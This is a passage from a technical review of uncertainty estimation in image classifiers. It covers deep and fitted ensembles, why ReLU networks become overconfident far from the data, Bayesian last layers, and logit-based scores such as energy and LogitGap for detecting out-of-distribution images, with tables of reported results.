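The corrupted images all belonged to classes the networks were trained on. To test images outside those classes, Ovadia and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 classifiers on images of house numbers. The ensemble's predictions had high entropy, as they should, but those of a single network with temperature scaling had even higher entropy. So a fitted temperature can considerably lower confidence on unfamiliar images, even though it doesn't reliably calibrate that confidence.

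The results were less encouraging for networks trained on digits. Ovadia and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST and tested it on notMNIST letters, and most of the methods gave very confident answers. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight rather than one, was the least confident. It was also the least accurate on ordinary digits, and the researchers found it difficult to get working on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

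### When all the members make the same mistake

The original study already contained a hint of this problem. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ranked the printed letters by how much their digit networks disagreed about them. The networks agreed most on "I", which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that looked less like digits.

Kardan, Sharma and Stanley (2021), in *Towards Consistent Predictive Confidence through Fitted Ensembles*, found that such agreement can be widespread. They trained 50 convolutional networks on MNIST and tested them on notMNIST. On about 34% of the letters, all 50 networks were more than 95% confident.

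Kardan and colleagues compare this figure with the combined output of another ensemble, so it presumably refers to the averaged probabilities. If so, at most four of the 50 networks could have preferred a different digit on any of these letters. A network that prefers a different digit gives the ensemble's top digit a probability of at most 0.5, so five such networks would bring the average down to 0.95 or less. Adding more networks of the same kind would barely reduce the confidence on these letters.

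The likely reason is that the networks learn from the same digits, with the same design and loss, so they may all come to rely on the same strokes and curves. Their random starting weights change the details of what they learn, but apparently not enough to make them disagree about a third of the letters.

### Fitted ensembles

Kardan and colleagues proposed giving the members of an ensemble different tasks so that they differ. In a "fitted ensemble" for ten digits, one network learns the usual ten classes, and four others learn which pair a digit belongs to, each with a different set of pairs. For example, one chooses between {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7} and {8, 9}, and another between {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} and {9, 0}.

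An image of a 3 belongs to every pair that contains 3, so the probability of "3" should never exceed the probability of any of those pairs. The fitted ensemble enforces this by taking the lowest of the five relevant probabilities. If the ordinary network gives "3" a probability of 0.98 but one of the others gives {2, 3} only 0.30, the final value for "3" is at most 0.30. The ten final values need not sum to one, so all of them can be close to zero. This lets the ensemble reject an image, which a softmax classifier cannot do.

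Five fitted ensembles, with 25 networks in total, were highly confident on about 15.5% of the letters, compared with 34% for the 50 ordinary networks. The fitted ensembles rejected about 15% of the letters. Their accuracy on familiar images did not fall. On CIFAR-10 it was 93.4%, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary ensemble of five networks.

Part of this improvement is automatic, because taking the lowest of several numbers reduces confidence on every image, including familiar ones. On ordinary ImageNet test images, a two-network ensemble had an average confidence of 78.0% and an accuracy of 76.3%. A fitted ensemble of three networks had an average confidence of 64.1% and an accuracy of 76.5%, so it was underconfident by about 12 points.

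But average confidence fell more on wrong answers, from 52.9% to 30.0%, than on correct ones, from 85.8% to 74.7%. This widened the gap between them from 33 points to 45.

Kardan and colleagues also tested the ImageNet classifiers on unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for using confidence to separate these from familiar images. The ensemble in the last column consists of two ready-made networks of different depths.

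| Unfamiliar images | One network | Two networks, same design | Fitted ensemble | Two networks, different depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random two-valued noise | 67% | 90% | 95% | 87% |
| Gaussian noise | 67% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Textures | 72% | 77% | 81% | 77% |
| House numbers | 40% | 38% | 83% | 97% |

Averaging two networks of the same design helped a lot with noise but not with house numbers. The AUROC of 38% means that the ensemble was usually more confident about a house number than about an ImageNet photograph. The pair with different depths did far better, but its networks were also deeper and more accurate than the others, so the difference in design may not fully explain the result.

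The AUROC of 90% on Gaussian noise also looks better than it is. A threshold low enough for the two-network ensemble to accept 95% of the ImageNet photographs would also make it accept 99% of the noise images, compared with 42% for the fitted ensemble. But an ordinary ensemble of two is a weak baseline, because its confidence cannot fall much below 0.5 when both members are nearly certain.

In another experiment, Kardan and colleagues trained one ensemble on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and another on the other half, so each was tested on some objects it had never learned. They chose the class with the highest probability across both ensembles, which meant that an ensemble confident about an unfamiliar object could override the other's correct answer. Ordinary ensembles of three networks reached 82.4% accuracy, and fitted ensembles reached 83.5%. Both are about ten points below the ensembles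 trained on all ten classes, so the fitted ensembles recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

### Whether one larger network does as well

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single member, and the same compute could go to a larger network instead. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether an ensemble has any advantage over a larger network, and whether disagreement among its members is what makes it less confident on shifted images.

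They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. This is zero when one class has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. With this measure, an ensemble's uncertainty divides exactly into two parts:

ensemble uncertainty = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement between them

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. Suppose two networks both choose "cat", one with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other with (0.6, 0.4). Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.48, with a mean of 0.33. The averaged prediction, (0.75, 0.25), has an uncertainty of 0.375, so the disagreement is 0.045. The measure can therefore be above zero even when the ensemble's confidence, here 0.75, equals the mean of its members' confidences.

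Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks, using ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. As earlier studies had found, the members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But when the researchers compared shifted and familiar images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, nearly all the difference disappeared. The remaining difference was a few percentage points at most, or not statistically significant.

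This is a serious problem for the idea that ensembles catch the confident mistakes of single networks. To do so, the members would each have to be nearly certain but predict different classes, like the five networks at 0.99 that split 3–1–1. Such conflicts should be rare on familiar images, because networks that are nearly certain are usually right. If they are also rare on shifted images, averaging mainly lowers confidence where the single networks were already less confident.

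However, all of the shifted images in this study belonged to known classes. They were newly collected photographs, photographs from another source, or corrupted versions of the originals. The pattern might not hold for objects outside the known classes or for pure noise. The agreement on notMNIST suggests that it sometimes holds for such images, but the large improvement on noise from averaging two ImageNet networks suggests that there are exceptions.

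Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four 18-layer residual networks with one wider network that performed equally well on familiar images. The two were also equally good on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, with a Brier score of about 0.21. (The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.) They tended to improve on the same images in that set, with a correlation of 0.76 between the ensemble's gains over a single small network and the wide network's gains.

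The researchers then extended the comparison to 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. A single network's performance on familiar images largely predicted its performance on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend, even when they combined networks of different designs.

Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network and found no improvement under medium or strong corruption. This seems to contradict the results of Abe and colleagues, but a network with twice as many filters does not necessarily match an ensemble on familiar images, and Abe and colleagues chose a network that did. They acknowledge that such a network can be difficult to train and still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance, but they object to treating disagreement as a safeguard that single networks lack.

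### What disagreement measures

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied why the networks in an ensemble disagree. If someone collected new training images and trained a classifier again, its prediction for an image could change because of the new training images or the new random start. An ordinary deep ensemble varies only the random start and the order of the training images.

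To separate the two causes, Jain and Bates made several versions of the training set, each with random weights on the images, and trained a full ensemble on every version. For CIFAR-10, they used ten versions and trained ten networks on each. Changing the training data caused only about 0.21 times as much uncertainty as random training on CIFAR-10, and 0.50 times as much on ImageNet. Ordinary ensembles captured most of the uncertainty from random training, with estimates about 94% as large on CIFAR-10 and 91% as large on ImageNet.

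This explains well why deep ensembles work even though they leave the training data unchanged. It also shows their limits. If every network of a given design makes the same mistake, whatever its random start and however the training images are weighted, that mistake adds nothing to either kind of disagreement. The theory connecting these measurements to ideal Bayesian uncertainty also assumes that the network can represent the true relation between images and labels, and it is unclear what that would mean for a square of noise, which has no correct label.

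### Cheaper ensembles and the loss of disagreement

Much of the work in 2026 is on getting the benefits of an ensemble without training several complete networks. A last-layer ensemble uses one network to extract features from the image and attaches many small classifiers, called heads, to the end. Feature extraction, which takes the most compute, runs only once. But the heads all learn from the same features, so they tend to become nearly identical.

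Gillis, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this collapse in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*. Even when they forced the heads of a small convolutional network to have very different weights, the variance between the heads' predictions on familiar images was only 0.00005, compared with 0.022 between ten separately trained networks.

They therefore added a penalty for correlated activity in the heads, which raised the variance to 0.0093. ECE on familiar images fell from 13.5% to 9.0%, though the ten separate networks did much better, at 3.5%.

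The penalty also helped detect unfamiliar images. Gillis, Xu and colleagues attached 32 heads to each of two stronger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and used the disagreement between the heads, instead of softmax confidence, as the detection signal. The table gives the AUROC.

| Network | Unfamiliar images | Heads with different weights | Heads with uncorrelated activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Similar to the familiar ones | 84.3% | 85.8% |
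| ResNet-18 | House numbers | 89.2% | 91.2% |
| Wide ResNet | Similar to the familiar ones | 87.8% | 88.1% |
| Wide ResNet | House numbers | 92.2% | 94.6% |

The gains are modest but statistically significant, except for similar images on the wide network. Heads with the same structure but no penalty reached only 72.5% and 75.8% on the ResNet-18, so the improvement came from the penalty. These percentages measure ranking by disagreement, not how low the averaged softmax confidence is.

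Disagreement might also collapse between separately trained models as they become larger. Gillis, Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirsch on collapse and note that long training makes it more likely, but their own experiments concern heads that share a network. One possible reason is that a large network behaves like an average of independent smaller ones. If it averaged ten, the variance between large networks would be a tenth of that between small ones, even if their average prediction were the same. Disagreement could therefore drop without the large networks being more confident or more often right. Abe and colleagues found similar gains for ensembles and a wider network, which is compatible with this explanation but does not establish it.

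In *Perturb and Correct*, Quint (2026) creates an ensemble from a single trained network. The method randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then adjusts the following layer so that its output on a sample of training images stays close to the original. Repeating this with different random changes produces networks whose predictions are similar on familiar images but may differ on unfamiliar ones. Quint tested the method on CIFAR-10 classifiers and on a vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters trained on ImageNet, and reports that the predictions differ usefully on unfamiliar data, with much less training and storage than a deep ensemble needs. Running the ensemble still takes longer than running one network, because each member must process the image from the first altered layer onwards.

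According to Quint's analysis, the method fails when the random changes affect an unfamiliar image in much the same way as they affect the training images. The correction then cancels the changes on that image too, so the members still largely agree, even if the image is far from anything in the training set.

Some methods measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images, so they don't need networks to disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg give several of these methods their top rating for detecting unfamiliar images, and they use roughly as much computation as one network. In principle, they can flag an image that every member of an ensemble would confidently misclassify, but only if the network gives that image unusual features. As Gillis, Xu and colleagues point out, a network trained only to classify may give familiar images and very different ones the same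 features, and then neither distances nor extra heads can tell them apart.

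## Why logits become large, and when they do not, from 2018

A classifier gives an unfamiliar image a confident answer when the top logit is much larger than the others. Subramanya and colleagues argued in 2017 that scaling up the input is enough to widen this gap. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a large family of networks, those built with rectified linear units (ReLUs), once the input is far enough from the training data. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

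### Logits on a straight line away from the data

For any given image, each ReLU in the network either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches, the network as a whole is an affine function: each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A network has finitely many units and so finitely many on-off patterns, which divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Convolutions, residual connections and average or max pooling do not change this. Within one region, the logits for an image x are

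f(x) = Vx + a

Each class has one row of V, which holds its pixel weights, and one entry of a, which is its constant.

Now multiply all the pixel values of an image by a growing number α. The resulting inputs αx lie on a ray from the origin, which is a black image if 0 stands for black. A straight line between two points of a region never leaves that region, so a ray that has left a region cannot return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

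α (v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

where v_k is the row of V for class k. The second part is fixed, while the first grows in proportion to α. The class with the largest v·x therefore gains an ever larger lead over all the others, and its confidence tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows of V in any region, since their logits would then rise at the same rate indefinitely. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak, because it is hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks it unless its output is constant. The result holds for almost every direction, except those in which the logits of two classes tie for the steepest rise.

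Suppose the gap in a two-class network grows by 0.5 per unit of distance and the constants are zero. Confidence is then 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). At distance 1, the gap is 0.5 and the confidence is 0.62. At distance 10, the gap is 5 and the confidence is 0.993. The input at distance 10 has larger values than the input at distance 1 but contains no more evidence for the class.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, so this network reaches a confidence of 0.993 at distance 20 instead of 10. Any other fixed temperature also only changes the distance at which confidence becomes extreme. A rule that rejects answers below a certain confidence fails for the same reason.

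Radial basis function networks do not behave like this. Each logit is a sum of terms, each of which shrinks as the input gets farther from a stored training example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and they conclude that extreme confidence far from the data comes from the architecture of ReLU networks.

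### What happens when pixels have limits

Real pixel values are bounded, for example between 0 and 1, so no valid image lies far along a ray, and the region where confidence tends to 1 may lie entirely outside the range of valid images. The theorem therefore does not by itself explain confident errors on ordinary photographs or on noise from a faulty camera, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not directly cover vision transformers, which contain operations that are not affine on regions, such as rescaling each image's features to a standard size.

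Hein and colleagues therefore tested ordinary networks on images inside and outside the valid range. They trained a LeNet on MNIST digits and residual networks on house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all with fairly strong weight decay. For the first two columns of results below, they made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing random values, then blurred the images and stretched them to the full range. They then searched for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value that would raise the confidence. For the last two columns, they scaled up uniform noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then brought the image back into the valid range by setting every value above 1 to 1.

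| Trained on | Average confidence on noise | After the search | Median multiplier for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.3% | 100% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 72.0% | 100% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 100% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 100% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The noise multiplier was only 1.5 for the digit network, which puts the noise barely outside the valid range, but 28 for the house-number network. The theorem guarantees that such a multiplier exists but does not limit its size.

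The last column is more relevant to real images because every image in it is valid. Nearly all of them still received a confidence above 95%. However, projection changes how the image looks as well as reducing its pixel values. With a multiplier of 8.1, about 88% of the values in uniform noise become exactly 1, so the image is almost white with scattered darker specks. It is much brighter than the original noise but has less contrast, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 instead of 0.29. The high confidence therefore cannot simply be an effect of contrast. Like the search in the second column, this result shows that valid images with extreme confidence are easy to construct from noise, but it does not show that a camera would often produce them.

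Hein and colleagues also proposed two training methods, CEDA and ACET, that penalise confidence on noise. But they could still push a network trained with ACET, the stronger of the two, to 99.9% confidence by multiplying the noise by a large enough factor.

### A Bayesian last layer

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) attributed this overconfidence to using a single value for each weight. Training picks one set of weights, although many others would fit the training data almost as well. A Bayesian treatment replaces each fixed weight with a bell curve of plausible values and averages the predictions over them. The researchers showed that for a two-class network, treating only the last layer this way is enough.

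Let m be the mean logit gap between the two classes for an image, and v the variance of the gap over the plausible weights. A standard approximation of the averaged prediction replaces the gap m with

m / √(1 + (π/8) v)

Along a ray, m grows in proportion to distance. The spread of the gap, √v, does too, because uncertain weights multiply ever larger features. The two growth rates cancel, so the adjusted gap approaches a fixed number and the confidence stays below a limit less than 1.

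In the earlier example, suppose that the rise of 0.5 per unit of distance is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The confidence is 0.62 at distance 1 and 0.82 at distance 10, and it never exceeds about 0.83. Dividing the gap does not change its sign, so the network still predicts the same class and keeps its accuracy.

This limit can be high. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the limit would be above 0.999. Far from the data, each plausible set of weights gives one class a probability near 1, so the averaged confidence is close to the share of these sets that favor the same class. The confidence of an ensemble is likewise close to a share of votes when each network's confidence is near 1. If almost all the plausible sets of weights favor the same class, averaging hardly lowers the confidence.

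Kristiadi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which fits the bell curve to an already trained network without retraining it. They first tested it on two-class versions of four datasets and on uniform noise multiplied by 100. On this noise, the ordinary networks averaged at least 98.8% confidence and the Bayesian ones between 50.6% and 67.5%, where the minimum with two classes is 50%. But average confidence on familiar test images also fell, for example from 96.3% to 76.4% on the CIFAR-10 pair. Since the predictions barely changed, some of the Bayesian networks were probably underconfident on familiar images.

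The theorem covers only two classes, but the paper also tests networks with ten and a hundred. The table gives average confidence before and after making the last layer Bayesian. The unfamiliar images are handwritten letters for the MNIST network, CIFAR-10 photographs for the SVHN network, and house numbers for the other two networks. The noise is uniform, multiplied by 2,000.

| Trained on | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Multiplied noise |
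|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% → 98.4% | 82.3% → 70.2% | 100.0% → 99.9% |
| SVHN | 98.5% → 93.2% | 70.4% → 43.4% | 98.7% → 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% → 92.8% | 62.5% → 45.9% | 98.7% → 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% → 74.6% | 53.5% → 42.7% | 99.5% → 5.9% |

Kristiadi and colleagues write that all their Bayesian methods did well on the distant noise, but the last-layer method failed completely on MNIST. Almost all the plausible weights for that network's last layer probably led to the same class. Making every layer Bayesian, which takes more computation, lowered the confidence to 55.6%, still far above the minimum of 10%. In the other three networks, the last-layer method worked very well on the noise and moderately well on images with normal pixel values.

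The tuning also contributed to these results. Kristiadi and colleagues set the width of the bell curve to give high confidence on held-out familiar images and low confidence on uniform noise. The distant noise in the test was the same kind of noise, scaled up.

Later that year, the same researchers addressed the remaining overconfidence in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). In a Bayesian ReLU network, the variance of a logit grows only with the square of the distance from the data. Its standard deviation therefore grows at the same rate as its mean, so confidence levels off instead of falling to the minimum. The researchers add an infinite set of extra ReLU features whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean, and the prediction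 becomes completely uncertain far from the data.

### Why training keeps enlarging the logits

Logits can also become large on ordinary inputs, because increasing them can lower cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The table shows this loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's predicted probability, for logits that differ only in scale.

| Logits | Loss if the first class is true | Loss if the second class is true |
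|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| (10, 5, 0) | 0.007 | 5.007 |

Scaling up a network's logits changes the loss but not the prediction. Scaling them up by a small factor lowers the loss if the true class's logit is above the average logit, with each class weighted by its current probability. This is always true for a correctly classified image, unless all the logits are equal. For a misclassified image, scaling up the logits usually raises the loss.

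After a large network has learned to classify nearly all its training images correctly, it can therefore keep lowering its loss by enlarging the logits. Guo and colleagues had linked this stage of training to overconfidence. Errors on new images would favor smaller logits, but the network is not trained on those images.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed this growth in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*. They trained a 40-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average norm (length) of the logit vector across epochs. The norm kept rising for CIFAR-10 images, and it also rose for images of house numbers, which the network never saw in training. This is expected if the growth comes from the weights, because the same weights process every image. For example, doubling the weights and constants of the last layer doubles the logits for every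 input.

Wei and colleagues concluded that growing logit norms are a cause of overconfidence and proposed LogitNorm, a loss that keeps the norm fixed during training. However, the norm is only an indirect measure of confidence. The logits (102, 101, 100) have a norm of 175 and the logits (2, 1, 0) have a norm of 2.2, but both give a confidence of 0.67.

### Measured logits on unfamiliar images

Most direct measurements show that unfamiliar images have smaller top logits than familiar ones, even though the theorem and the growth of norms both suggest that unfamiliar images should have large logits.

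Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, trained a small convolutional network to 99.65% accuracy on MNIST. They compared its logits for correctly classified digits with its logits for several kinds of image that it misclassified: digits partly hidden by a black square, Gaussian and uniform noise, CIFAR-10 photographs, pictures of clothing, and adversarial images (digits slightly altered to fool the network). The mean of the ten logits was clearly higher for the correctly classified digits than for any other group. They attribute this to the network's filters responding weakly when an unfamiliar image lacks the patterns they were trained to detect.

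Lower logits did not always mean lower confidence. Ranking images by softmax confidence gave an AUROC of only 24.1% for separating correctly classified digits from Gaussian noise, and 21.2% for separating them from uniform noise. The network was therefore usually more confident about noise than about a digit it had classified correctly.

A noise image can have a lower top logit and a lower mean logit than a digit and still get higher confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a digit has the logits (12, 2, 1) and a noise image has (5, −10, −10). The noise image's top class leads the next class by 15, compared with 10 for the digit, so its confidence is higher.

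Measurements of a newer network are clearer because they separate the top logit from the rest. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports both for a 50-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The third column below is the difference between the first two, and the last is the confidence that this difference would give if the nine other logits were equal.

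| Images | Top logit | Mean of the other nine | Gap | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 9.02 | −0.12 | 9.14 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.69 | 0.40 | 7.29 | 99.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.19 | 0.57 | 6.62 | 98.8% |
| Textures | 5.54 | 0.85 | 4.69 | 92.4% |
| House numbers | 5.51 | 0.84 | 4.67 | 92.2% |

The top logit is lower on every set of unfamiliar images than on the familiar images, and the other logits are higher, so the gap between the top logit and the others is smaller. On house numbers, the gap is about half as large as on familiar images. Average confidence there could still be as high as 92%, but it is probably lower because unequal logits and differences between images both reduce it.

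A network can be overconfident on unfamiliar images even when their logits are smaller than those for familiar images. Softmax flattens out near 1, so once training has enlarged all the logits, halving the gap between the largest logit and the others may barely lower the confidence. For example, a two-class network with a gap of 2 on familiar images and 1 on unfamiliar ones has confidences of 0.88 and 0.73. If further training multiplies both gaps by five, the confidences rise to 0.99995 and 0.993, even though the gap is still twice as large on familiar images.

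In this network, the mean of all ten logits is lower for familiar images (about 0.8) than for unfamiliar ones (between 1.1 and 1.3), unlike in the network that Aigrain and Detyniecki studied. Both networks appear to produce a lower top logit on unfamiliar photographs.

Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP. In one version of CLIP, the average top logit was 30.8 on ImageNet photographs, 28.7 on textures, and 26.5 on photographs of unlisted plants and animals.

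### Scores that use the raw logits

If unfamiliar images have smaller top logits, a detector can score images by their logits instead of the softmax confidence. The simplest such score is the maximum logit, which *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) proposed for recognising objects from unlisted classes. Earlier studies had found that such objects tend to have weaker features, and softmax removes much of this information.

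The energy score, which Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses all the logits. With the sign chosen so that familiar images score high, it is

log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

This is the logarithm of the number by which softmax divides. It is never below the maximum logit and never more than log K above it, so with one dominant class the two scores are almost the same. They are also directly related to confidence:

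log(confidence) = maximum logit − energy score

Subtracting the energy score from the maximum logit cancels any constant added to all the logits. For logits (2, 1, 0), the maximum is 2 and the energy score is 2.41, while for (102, 101, 100) they are 102 and 102.41. The confidence is 0.67 in both cases.

Raw logits are useful only if their overall level carries information. Cross-entropy doesn't directly ensure this, because adding the same number to all the logits of an image leaves the loss unchanged. In practice, the level seems to stay fairly stable within a network, so a high maximum logit usually also means a large gap between it and the other logits. Raw logits also avoid the flattening of confidence near 1, where gaps of 5 and 10 give almost the same confidence but are easy to tell apart as logits.

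Liang and colleagues proposed a score called LogitGap, the average difference between the top logit and the others. They restrict it to the classes with the highest logits, because the least likely classes mostly add noise. They also show that different logits can give the same confidence. The logits (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50) both give a confidence of 0.70, although the top logit is much higher in the second set.

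They also give a proof that their score is at least as good as softmax confidence, but it requires a temperature above 2(K − 1), or 1,998 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. CLIP normally uses 0.01, so the proof has little bearing on practice. At very high temperatures, softmax confidence is close to 1/K plus a small amount proportional to the average gap, so the two scores rank images almost identically. The case for LogitGap therefore depends on the experiments, in which it did better than the maximum logit, energy and softmax scores with CLIP.

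### Why unfamiliar images often have weak features

The last layer of a network turns a vector of features into logits. If its constants are small, the logit of class k is

(length of the class's weight vector) × (length of the feature vector) × cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between the two vectors. The length of the feature vector, or feature norm, is the same for every class. Halving it halves all the logits, which has exactly the same effect as a temperature of 2.

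*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses this formula to explain why softmax confidence separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 75% to 99% on common tests, even though researchers often write that it cannot recognise unfamiliar images. Methods designed for this task typically add only 1 to 5 points.

Pearce and colleagues' main explanation is that a deep network acts as a filter. Training makes the later layers respond to patterns that distinguish the known classes and discard everything else. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these patterns, so its feature norm is small. Any it does contain rarely occur in the usual combination, so its feature vector does not point clearly towards any class. In 18-layer residual networks, the researchers found that both the feature norm and the largest cosine tended to be lower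 for unfamiliar images.

The arrangement of the classes in the last layer also matters. In trained networks, the weight vectors have similar lengths and point in evenly spread directions, which leaves large areas of low confidence between them. Pearce and colleagues trained LeNet on three classes of digit, with the last layer's weights either learned or fixed in various arrangements. Accuracy was around 99.5% in every case, but the network was good at separating digits from pictures of clothing only when the weights were learned or evenly spread.

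*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly each layer of a network responds to an image, excluding the constants that the layer adds. Kang and colleagues tested a small MNIST network and a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, rotating the test images or adding noise in growing amounts. In the later layers, the response shrank as the images became more distorted, and this reduction accumulated from layer to layer. The features of distorted images lay increasingly in directions to which the next layer's weights barely respond.

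When the signal from the image fades, the constants determine more of the output. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the constants alone gave a prediction close to the class frequencies in the training data. For ten equally common classes, that means about 10% each, the ideal answer for an image with no recognisable content. Across eight datasets, predictions moved closer to this kind of constant prediction as the test data became easier to distinguish from the training data.

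*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that the features of unfamiliar images cluster around a single point. Fading signals could produce such a cluster, because the constants are the same for every image.

This is compatible with the ReLU theorem because the two results concern different changes to the image. Multiplying an image by a large number keeps its pattern and strengthens every response until the constants no longer matter, which drives confidence towards 1. Adding noise or rotating the image changes the pattern, and the filters may then respond so weakly that little besides the constants remains, which drives the prediction towards the class frequencies. We cannot tell from either result how confident a network will be on a particular unfamiliar image, and a prediction can move towards 10% per class while remaining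 far from it. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network still had an average confidence of 77% on Gaussian noise.

### Brightness, noise and shared features

Brightness has the most predictable effect on logits. Brightening an image by multiplying its pixel values strengthens the patterns already in it, which is why VGG-16 became more confident about a photograph that Subramanya and colleagues brightened by 30%. Contrast should have a similar effect on filters that detect edges, since they respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, but the experiments described here do not test this because they do not vary contrast separately from brightness.

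Noise has no consistent effect on confidence. Three studies tested networks trained on the same handwritten digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel's fully connected network had an average confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise. Aigrain and Detyniecki's convolutional network was usually more confident about noise than about digits. Hein and colleagues' LeNet averaged only 46% on blurred noise, and its confidence separated that noise from digits almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.8%. The studies used different kinds of noise, networks and training. On CIFAR-10, Aigrain and Detyniecki's wide residual network separated Gaussian noise from correctly classified photographs with an AUROC of 96.1%, the reverse of their result on digits. Random pixels apparently activate the learned filters strongly in some networks and weakly in others.

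The distance between images in pixel values is therefore a poor guide to their logits, and what the images show matters more. In the measurements by Liang and colleagues, the unfamiliar images with the highest top logits came from CIFAR-100, whose small photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects most resemble the familiar ones. House numbers and textures had much lower top logits. Pearce and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about why softmax confidence fails on common tests. They attributed the failures less to extrapolation into distant parts of the feature space than to overlap, where an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one. Pretrained networks had less of this overlap.

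*COSTARR* (2025), a paper on recognising unknown classes, discusses the related familiarity hypothesis, which holds that detectors based on logits or softmax reject an unknown object only when familiar features are missing, not when unexpected ones are present. The explanation is that the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight when it computes a class's logit, and a weight near zero suppresses the feature. If a network knows cats but not foxes, a fox's fur and pointed ears may raise the "cat" logit, while the features that distinguish it from a cat have weights near zero and hardly lower that logit.

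Deliberately constructed images are also an exception to the pattern of weak features. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses low feature norms to recognise unfamiliar images, but notes that unrecognisable or adversarial images can still activate a network's filters. Kang and colleagues likewise found that predictions on adversarial images did not move towards the constant. However, such images don't always have a high top logit. In Aigrain and Detyniecki's digit network, the top logit averaged 16.5 for correct digits and 10.8 for images from an attack that makes many small changes in succession. They suggest that an attack can raise confidence more easily by lowering the other classes' logits than by raising the target's. A maximum-logit detector could therefore catch some of these images even when their confidence is high.

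Features with small norms can also mislead detectors that measure distance from the training data. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, compares an image's features with the average features of each class, accounting for how much the features normally vary. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that in some pretrained networks this score depends strongly on the feature norm, and that unfamiliar images with small norms can pass as familiar. When the researchers halved the feature norms of the unfamiliar images, the detector accepted all of them. Rescaling all feature vectors to the same length reduced the problem and greatly improved detection. Detectors based on the feature norm itself may need specially trained networks, according to the paper.

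## Tests on noisy, swapped and out-of-distribution images, 2022 to 2024

Random noise raises the confidence of some networks and lowers that of others, so measuring what an ensemble changes requires giving the same images to a single network and to an ensemble of the same design. Njieutcheu Tassi (2024) did this on four datasets in *Monte Carlo Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* and reported average confidence directly, which most earlier studies of ensembles did not. This doctoral thesis, submitted to the Technical University of Munich in February 2023 and accepted in July 2024, extends the tests on noisy and swapped images from the 2022 workshop paper. The goal was for confidence to be below 50% on wrong answers and above 50% on right ones, so that a threshold could separate them.

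### Four datasets and two sizes of network

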